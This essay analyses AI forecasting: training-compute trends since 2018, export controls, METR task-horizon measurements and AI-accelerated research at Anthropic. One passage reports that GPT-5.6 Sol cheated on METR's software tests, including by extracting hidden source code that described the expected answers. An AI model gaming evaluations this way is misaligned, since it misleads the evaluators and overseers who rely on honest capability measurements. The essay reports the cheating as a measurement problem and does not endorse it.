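Few buyers wanted gigahertz for their own sake. They wanted programs to run faster, and clock speed was one of the factors that made this happen. For work that divides well,

performance = clock speed × work per tick × number of cores

When factors multiply, their growth rates roughly add up, so a trend in performance can continue after one factor stops growing if the others grow faster. The break in the clock-speed trend gave chipmakers a reason to invest in the other two factors. In April 2005 a blog post from the chip-design industry, *Live Law, Dying Corollaries*, called rising clock speed a "dying corollary" of Moore's law, which still held. It reported that the roadmap's design group expected chips for specialised devices to contain 359 processing engines by 2016, up from 18 in 2004.

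Anyone extending a trend needs to ask whether people will pay to continue that trend itself or see it as one of several ways to get what they want. Clock speed was a means to better performance, and chipmakers stopped pursuing higher clock speeds within a year once doing so became too expensive. A component is easier to replace when buyers don't pay for it directly and a substitute is already in development. The same question applies to AI training compute, which companies have begun to use in different ways.

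Forecasters can also use substitution to excuse a failed projection, because after a trend breaks they can usually find a broader measure that is still growing. In 2003 the natural broad measure of processor progress was the speed of an ordinary program on a single processor, and its growth slowed too. The trend survived in supercomputing and graphics, where the work divides easily, but much less well for software that nobody could or would rewrite. A forecaster who expects substitution should name the broader measure before the break and say who would have to change what they do. Multicore processors required changes from programmers worldwide as well as from chipmakers, and the roadmap did not coordinate programmers.

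## AI training compute since 2018

In "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. It had risen 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 program that recognised objects in photographs, and AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in October 2017. Before 2012 the doubling time had been about two years, close to Moore's law.

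OpenAI thought the growth in training compute might continue for several more years, and said it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". It gave no numerical forecast, and warned that cost would eventually limit the growth and that past trends could not show how long it would last.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, allows a test. OpenAI's post measures compute in petaflop/s-days. One unit is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlexNet took 0.0058 units, so a 300,000-fold rise puts AlphaGo Zero at about 1,740 units, or 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A doubling every 3.4 months is growth of about 11.5x a year (2 to the power 12/3.4). October 2017 to March 2023 is 65 months, or 19 doublings, which gives

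projected compute = 1.5 × 10²³ × 2^(65/3.4) ≈ 8.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimates GPT-4's training compute at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By that estimate, the projection is more than 4,000 times too high.

The inputs are rough, but the projection would still be far too high with better ones. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three. Multiplying or dividing the starting figure by three gives an overshoot by a factor of between 1,400 and 13,000. Using OpenAI's rounder growth figure of 10x a year instead of 11.5x gives a factor of about 2,000.

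The choice of starting point matters much more, because AlphaGo Zero was far above the trend line. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the line to 20,000 units when GPT-3 came out in mid-2020. Extending their line back to October 2017 gives about 34 units, a fiftieth of AlphaGo Zero's total. Extending it forward to March 2023 gives 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 80 times too high. A forecast that started from AlphaGo Zero was therefore too high by a factor of 50 because of the starting point and by a further factor of 80 because of the growth rate.

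AlphaGo Zero was an odd starting point because it generated its own training data by playing against itself, whereas GPT-4 learned largely from text that people had already written. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute on the simulated games than on training the model, and OpenAI's total appears to include the games.

The earlier trend in AI training compute ended without a sudden shock. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero two and a half years earlier. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 forum post, reported that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten doublings on the earlier trend.

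OpenAI's own history of the period suggests why compute had grown so fast. Between 2012 and 2014 most researchers used one to eight graphics processors, since few had the infrastructure for more. By 2016 large projects used 10 to 100, and new methods then let them spread the work over many more. Much of the growth was probably a one-time catch-up, as researchers learned to use hardware that companies could already afford, so the projection's error was in the model, in the sense used for IMF programmes.

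### The cost argument of 2022

In July 2018, Carey warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that the trend would soon become unaffordable. Lohn and Musser calculated when, using Google's advertised prices, at which one petaflop/s-day cost about $450. At those prices, GPT-3 would have cost at least $1.65 million. Their trend line reached just over a million petaflop/s-days at the end of 2021, or more than $450 million for one model. The table shows when the cost would have passed some familiar sums.

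| Date on the 2018 trend | Cost of the largest training run |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion, the cost of finding the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | $450 billion, the Apollo programme's yearly share of GDP applied to today's economy |
| June 2026 | The whole of US GDP |

Cheaper computing would have changed the last date only slightly. If the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, the date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. Even the faster rate is only 1.4x a year, while demand grows 11.5x a year.

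They also projected that by December 2025, training one model on the trend would require every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips by a factor of ten, the trend could have continued for only one more year. A third obstacle was communication between chips. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so chips have to keep exchanging results, which causes delays at large scale.

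Lohn and Musser were right that the 2018 trend could not last, and they noted that GPT-3 was already well below it. They expected growth to slow rather than stop, but they also expected developers to move away from using ever more compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described demand for the largest models as slowing. From GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose about 64-fold in less than three years, or 4.4x a year, which was much slower than the 2018 trend but still very fast.

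The cost argument still applies at the slower rate, but the limit comes later. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4x a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0x to 3.1x, and will pass $1 billion by 2027. At that rate, the cost of a run would take about 12 more years to reach the present size of the American economy, roughly $30 trillion. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) gives faster growth of 3.5x a year, which would shorten this to a little over eight years. In either case, companies would have to stop increasing their spending this fast well before a run cost that much.

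### Later estimates of the growth rate

In 2022 Epoch AI's researchers found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4x a year since 2010. Their *Training compute of frontier AI models* repeated the analysis with more data and four ways of choosing models: all notable models, frontier models, the top language models, and the top models of leading companies. All four showed compute growing 4x to 5x a year. The table compares some of the published rates with the growth from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4.

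| Models | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Selected large results (OpenAI's 2018 trend) | 2012–18 | 11.5x |
| AlphaGo Zero to GPT-4 | 2017–23 | 2.5x |
| Notable models | 2010–22 | 4x |
| AI models since 2010 | From 2010 | 4.4x |
| Frontier language models | From 2020 | 5x |

The 11.5x figure is too high because its trend line ends at AlphaGo Zero, an unusually large model, and the 2.5x figure is too low because its line starts there. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, from its fits as outliers.

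Smaller choices in fitting the trend also change the estimated growth rate. When Epoch AI fitted a trend to large language models from outside China, it found growth of 4.8x a year. Using only the largest model at each date, instead of the ten largest, lowered the estimate to 4.2x. Allowing the fit to split the data into segments of five models, instead of at least ten, introduced a break in late 2019 and gave 4.4x a year afterwards.

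Small differences in annual growth compound quickly. Epoch AI currently estimates that AI training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by about 1,000, and growth of 6x multiplies it by about 7,800. Even if the trend continues without a shock, a five-year projection is therefore uncertain by a factor of almost eight.

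### GPT-5 and the change of use in 2025

Each whole-number generation of GPT had used about 100 times more training compute than the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that on this pattern GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier.

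Developers train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text by processing a huge collection of it. In post-training, developers improve the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding correct answers to problems. Until recently, most models used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Around September 2024, developers found ways to teach models during post-training to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

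In one illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The estimated saving varies between benchmarks and is based on limited data.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and might have got a better result. Epoch AI thinks it chose not to because post-training a larger model needs more time, more experiments and more carefully prepared data, while competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding. If so, OpenAI changed its plan because it had found a cheaper way to improve its product, not because a supplier or government stopped it from building a larger GPT-5.

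Because of the change, the largest models were no longer reliably the best. The compute used in the largest training runs was still growing about 5x a year, or 56-fold over two and a half years. Yet most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model from Meta, did not clearly beat them.

OpenAI's total research compute kept rising. Using press reports and projections, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. It estimates that only about $500 million of the 2024 total went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Most analysts count only those final runs as training compute, so training compute can fall while a company buys far more chips.

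As with processor clock speeds, a forecaster has to choose the right measure of progress to project. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count compute trends among the inputs with real predictive value, because these trends follow from hardware economics. That seems more true of chip purchases than of single training runs, whose size also depends on how researchers use the chips.

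The definition of training compute has become harder to apply. If a company uses a large model to write training data for a small one, an analyst can count only the compute used to train the small model or add the compute used to train the large one. Analysts face the same choice about the compute used to generate AlphaGo Zero's self-play games.

Epoch AI expected the fall to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further growth would then require much more compute in total. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released models in the GPT-6 series, but there is no public estimate of their training compute, so nobody outside the company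 can check the prediction.

### American export controls and Chinese models

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making them. This policy shock came from outside the compute trend. Chinese models can be compared with models from other countries to look for its effect.

Epoch AI compared the growth of training compute for Chinese and non-Chinese language models, using data up to January 2025. It included models that were among the ten largest in their group when they were released, which left 49 from China and 60 from elsewhere. Compute grew 2.9x a year for the Chinese models and 4.8x a year for the others. For only the largest model in each group at each date, the rates were closer, at 3.1x and 4.2x.

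At these rates, the Chinese models fell behind by a further factor of about three between October 2022 and January 2025, or about two using the narrower gap. This would be the effect of the controls if they had caused all of the divergence.

The October 2022 export controls are unlikely to have caused the slowdown in Chinese growth, because both estimates of when it began are earlier. The best fit dates the slowdown to October 2021. An alternative fit, which allows a sudden jump as well as a change of slope, dates it to April 2021 and gives growth of 3.5x afterwards. However, Epoch AI's method allows at most one break per group, so it could have missed a second, smaller slowdown after the controls.

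The controls also took time to have an effect. Chinese companies could keep using chips they already had, and Nvidia sold them modified chips that met the first rules until the US government tightened the rules in October 2023. Because training runs last months, much of the effect would appear only towards the end of Epoch AI's data, where there are few models.

More recent evidence shows a large compute gap between American and Chinese labs but does not settle its cause. According to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*, Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* found that Anthropic had spent over ten times more on compute in a year than the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Export controls can cause such a gap by making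 chips scarce, but so can lower investment in Chinese companies.

The clearest evidence for an effect concerns China's own chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains that the controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of mass-producing chips. Weaker software would be a problem even without the controls. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) concludes that Chinese labs probably use domestic chips often to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Zhipu AI is a partial exception, since it trained an image generator entirely on domestic chips.

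If growth of 2.9x and 4.8x a year both continued for five years, the gap in compute would widen by another factor of 12. If the controls only imposed a delay, the gap would stay constant once Chinese growth recovered. The data to January 2025 are not enough to tell which is happening. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones in capability by an average of only seven months since 2023, so the compute gap is a poor measure of the performance gap.

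### The constraints on scaling to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about 4x a year until 2030, which would require a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. It estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow. In the table, an H100 is Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time of the study, and a token is a short piece of text or its equivalent in images and sound.

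| Constraint | Expected supply by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20–400 million H100s for training | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | Not a matter of supply | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

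The researchers expected power to become the first constraint. They started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s and needed 27 MW. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. They expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic to double efficiency again, and training to last three times longer, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 GW.

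Latency also limits the size of a training run, because a model processes its training data in batches, one after another, and each batch takes a minimum time to pass through all the model's layers. Developers can make the batches larger, but beyond some size this speeds up training very little. A larger model has more layers and needs more data, so at some scale training can't finish within a few months, however many chips a company owns.

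The study projects what is feasible. It does not address whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, and construction and finance have since become separate problems.

Data centre power has grown rapidly. Epoch AI reports that the largest AI data centres are approaching 1 GW and that a company can build one of that size in about two years. The largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, while a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would reach 20 million H100s in early 2029. But Meta's Hyperion should have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which implies a doubling time of nearly 11 months and would delay the date to about the start of 2030.

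A developer can also combine several sites, as the study expected. OpenAI took a step in that direction with GPT-4.5. OpenAI's chief system architect, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, said the company trained the model across more than one cluster because no single cluster had enough compute.

Chip supply has grown more slowly than training compute. The capacity of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. If the largest training runs grow 5x a year, their share of all capacity doubles annually, unless they also last longer. They still have room to grow this way, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, less than 10% each on average. A company with 10% could increase its share at most tenfold, enough for a little over three years of doubling. It could gain about three more years by raising the portion of its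 compute that goes into the final run from 10% to 80%. In practice, both gains would be smaller, since other companies also want chips and developers need compute to serve customers. Growth of 5x a year must therefore eventually slow towards the rate of chip supply, even without a shock.

The limits from data and latency remain largely untested. In mid-2026 the largest known training run was still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the lowest limit in the study's range for data. The move to post-training has also changed what developers are short of, since they now need problems with checkable answers as well as text. On latency, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* projected that moving data between chips would reduce efficiency above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 40 times the compute used for Grok 4.

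Some forecasters expect a slowdown before 2030 anyway. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, projects that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–29 and that natural text will run out around the same time.

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would require growth of about 3x a year from Grok 4, well below the historical rate. It is unknown whether the largest runs have kept up with that historical rate since Grok 4. Growth of 5x a year from GPT-4 would have brought the largest runs to about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026, more than eight times Grok 4. No public estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists among the models it has tested. Their developers may have trained them with far more compute than Grok 4, or may have kept using most of their chips for other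 purposes.

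## AI task horizons: faster than projected, and dependent on compute

Growth in training compute matters mainly because it makes AI models more capable. METR's time horizon measures this capability in hours of human work, and forecasters extend its trend much as they did the trend in compute. In March 2025 METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and over the following year it grew roughly twice as fast.

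*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, which takes a person about three seconds, is to say which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. The longest takes about 30 hours.

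METR then paid skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and timed each attempt. The more than 800 attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, except for 21 tasks whose length the researchers estimated.

Each AI model tries each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR scores every attempt as a success or a failure and fits a logistic curve to the results:

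chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The value of β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, its chance of success on a five-hour task is 20% on the same curve.

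The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean an even chance on each one. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

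Kwa and colleagues plotted the horizons of 12 leading models against their release dates. GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025 and added in a later version of the paper, had a horizon of 110 minutes. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). If the trend continues, horizons will reach one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Like the compute projection, this one depends on developers continuing to add resources and improve their methods at the past pace.

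### The first year after the projection

The projection can already be checked against later models. METR's table of January 2026 gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed 346 days later, so the projection for it is

60 minutes × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes, or 3.2 hours

METR measured an AI task horizon of about 12 hours, nearly four times the projected length. At the projected rate, the horizon would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027, 13 months later.

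The 60-minute and 12-hour figures are not perfectly comparable, because METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations on 3 March 2026, after the first measurement and before the second. Even if the correction had changed the 60-minute figure by a fifth in either direction, the projection would only move to 2.5 or 3.8 hours.

Noise is a bigger problem. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The interval for the doubling time gives projections between 2.7 and 4.2 hours, so the outcome was probably above the projection, but by an uncertain amount. The starting point also matters, as it did with AlphaGo Zero. Starting from o3's 110 minutes raises the projection to 4.9 hours and reduces the miss to a factor of about 2.4, although METR measured o3 on an older set of tasks.

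Some well-informed forecasters were surprised too. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that progress had been only somewhat faster than before. He recalled arguments for very fast progress that might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The next month, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her software engineering forecasts already seemed much too conservative.

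The projection for AI task horizons was too low, whereas most of those in the earlier cases, including the one for training compute, were too high. It is also unusual because it can be compared with an actual outcome. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

### Why the trend looks steeper

Kwa and colleagues noted that o3 lay significantly above their trend line and suggested that growth might have sped up in 2024. Several later estimates support this. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the larger task set that METR introduced in January 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months. Poleg charts doubling times from METR's own results for models up to April 2026.

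| Estimate | Models | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days | 3.4x |
| Kwa and colleagues | 2024 | 143 days | 5.9x |
| Greenblatt | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9x |
| Greenblatt | 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5x |
| *METR Time Horizons* | From 2024 | about 3.5 months | about 10x |
| Poleg | All, to April 2026 | 188 days | 3.8x |
| Poleg | From 2023 | 129 days | 7.1x |

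The estimated trend depends heavily on the period chosen. Even for 2024 alone, the two estimates differ by 42 days. Starting the line just before a run of strong models produces a steep trend, while including every model since 2019 averages out any break in the trend.

Reasoning models are the most likely cause of a real change. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of capability clearly accelerated at about the time these models appeared in 2024. Post-training for reasoning models works best when a computer can check the answer. METR's tasks are all scored automatically, so they are the kind of task on which performance should have improved most. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may not extend far beyond programming and mathematics.

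It is harder to tell whether reasoning models changed the slope permanently, because the data so far would look much the same if the change were temporary. Post-training compute can grow rapidly only until it takes up a large share of total compute, so task horizons could grow unusually fast for a few years and then return to roughly the old growth rate from a higher level.

METR's choice of tasks also affects its horizon estimates. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR added longer ones. It had given GPT-5 a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the original set, whereas Lee, writing after the change, reports about three hours for the same model. The change of tasks cannot explain the gap between 3.2 and 12 hours, since the 60-minute and 12-hour figures both come from the newer set, but it makes comparisons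 with older published figures unreliable.

### The upper limit of the measurement

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model usually passes and tasks it usually fails. It has very few tasks left that are hard enough. Only five of the 228 in its set take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In May 2026, 14 months after the projection, METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that level were unreliable.

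METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in mid-2026, cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats cheating attempts, and METR did not regard any of the values as a reliable measure of the model's ability. At a doubling every four months, that range covers about a year and a half of progress.

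METR responded with a new set of tests in November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

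Some analysts estimate longer horizons indirectly, from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among the models METR has measured, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points in the index. Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate horizons of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest available models. Such estimates assume that the relationship continues beyond the range anyone has checked.

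Critics also dispute how well the horizon reflects ordinary work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people is small and biased. METR accepts some of this criticism. Kwa and colleagues gave real software problems from METR's projects to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times, so a one-hour horizon may correspond to only a few minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

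If the scale were wrong by a constant factor, forecasters could adjust for it. With horizons doubling every four months, a tenfold overestimate would delay every milestone by about 13 months. Kwa and colleagues found some evidence that the factor is constant. Models did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with a changing environment, but improved on them at a similar rate to other tasks.

Naam disagrees about the rate of growth as well as the level. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published in 2026 about AI models doing real tasks for their own staff. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after he adjusted for unclear requests and broken tools, and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates based on the capabilities index were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than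 METR's extended trend would predict.

These data are valuable, but employees choose which tasks to give a model. If they hand over harder or vaguer work as models improve, measured success will rise more slowly than ability. But other evidence supports the doubt about ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. METR's trend is therefore better evidence about well-specified software tasks than about jobs.

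### How slower compute growth would affect the horizon

The seven-month trend emerged while compute was growing several-fold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, asked what would happen to the horizon if that growth slowed. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C)

where Y is the 50% horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A is the quality of the algorithms. If A doubles, developers get as much from the same chips as they previously got from twice as many. F is a function that turns this "effective compute" into a horizon.

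The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and comes from economists' models of research:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute developers use for experiments, and k, β and λ are constants (this β is unrelated to the one in METR's curve). More experiments bring faster progress, but each further improvement becomes harder to find if β is greater than zero. The equation does not include the number of researchers.

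Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms:

growth of A = k × E^λ / A^β

If E^λ grows faster than A^β, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster, until A catches up. If A^β grows faster, the fraction falls and progress slows. The growth rate therefore settles where the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which means

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Growth here means the change in the logarithm per year. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the adjustment because they think it takes only months while compute grows at its current rate.

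The horizon grows with both training compute and algorithms. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total research compute, C and E grow at the same rate as the total, and

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of total research compute

where ε is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute. Both the horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so ε must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, the growth of the horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Whitfill and colleagues put ε at about 0.454 and use an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. Together these give a factor of about 0.89, so doubling research compute would lengthen the horizon by about 85%.

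The researchers tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same methods, so A is fixed and only C changes. If ε is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points (R² = 0.906). Meta had trained the small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which wastes compute at some sizes. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

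This supports the first equation, though not strongly. The researchers inferred most of the horizons from other benchmarks, and they measured the Llama models directly but less carefully than METR usually does. The line also flattened slightly for the largest models. The result isn't evidence for or against the second equation, because the test held algorithms fixed.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its computing budget to 2030, as the press reported it in September 2025. The budget grows at about its past rate until around 2028, and then growth slows. In their model, this slowdown delays a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is shorter today, so more of its growth has to happen during the slowdown. OpenAI has since revised its spending plan,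 so these dates illustrate the method rather than provide a current forecast.

If the slight flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be much longer, with a one-week horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

As a simpler example of the proportional rule, suppose research compute grows 5x a year and the horizon doubles every four months. Going from 16 to 167 hours would then take 3.4 doublings.

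| Growth of compute per year | Horizon doubles every | From 16 to 167 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 5x | 4 months | 13.5 months |
| 4x | 4.6 months | 15.7 months |
| 2.5x | 7 months | 24 months |
| 2.2x | 8 months | 27 months |

The last row shows the growth rate halved. Because growth compounds, halving a rate of 5x a year gives the square root of 5, or about 2.2x a year, and the doubling time rises from four months to eight. The third row is close to the recent growth in newly sold AI chips.

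The rule is less suited to a short, complete halt in the growth of experimental compute. It would immediately give zero progress in algorithms, whereas in the underlying equation progress continues at a gradually falling rate, because researchers can still run experiments on the chips they have.

A more basic problem with the evidence is that any two quantities growing at steady rates grow in proportion to each other, whether or not one causes the other. The past data would fit equally well if something else that grew steadily, such as the number of researchers, had driven the horizon. A period in which only one of the rates changed would be more informative, and the years since 2024 may be one. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the horizon's growth rate rose by three-quarters. Under the model, the growth rate of research compute should have risen by as much, but training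 compute kept growing at around 5x a year. Either reasoning models made compute more effective for a time, or something outside the model now matters more.

### Whether AI research can replace compute

The main candidate is AI itself. If models can do the work of AI researchers, they can improve algorithms, leading to better models that improve algorithms further. In the extreme case, progress keeps accelerating without any additional chips, which researchers call a software-only singularity. Whitfill and colleagues say their model rules this out, because compute is the only input to research in their model.

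The best evidence that AI has begun to speed up research comes from Anthropic. METR's staff examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, up to 29 October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capabilities index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

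METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* summarises the argument that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers.

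Outsiders cannot check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain. It also noted that the index covers work that is easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast.

The published models alone could also fit a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview, with the same slope before and after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that this was a valid reading but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out because they continue along a steeper line. Including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. A few models over a few months are still limited evidence of a lasting change in slope.

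Naam also explains the acceleration by noting that Anthropic was behind its competitors for part of the period, and a company that is catching up can copy others' discoveries. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This only partly conflicts with METR's conclusion about compute, because spending also pays for staff and data, and the economists leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

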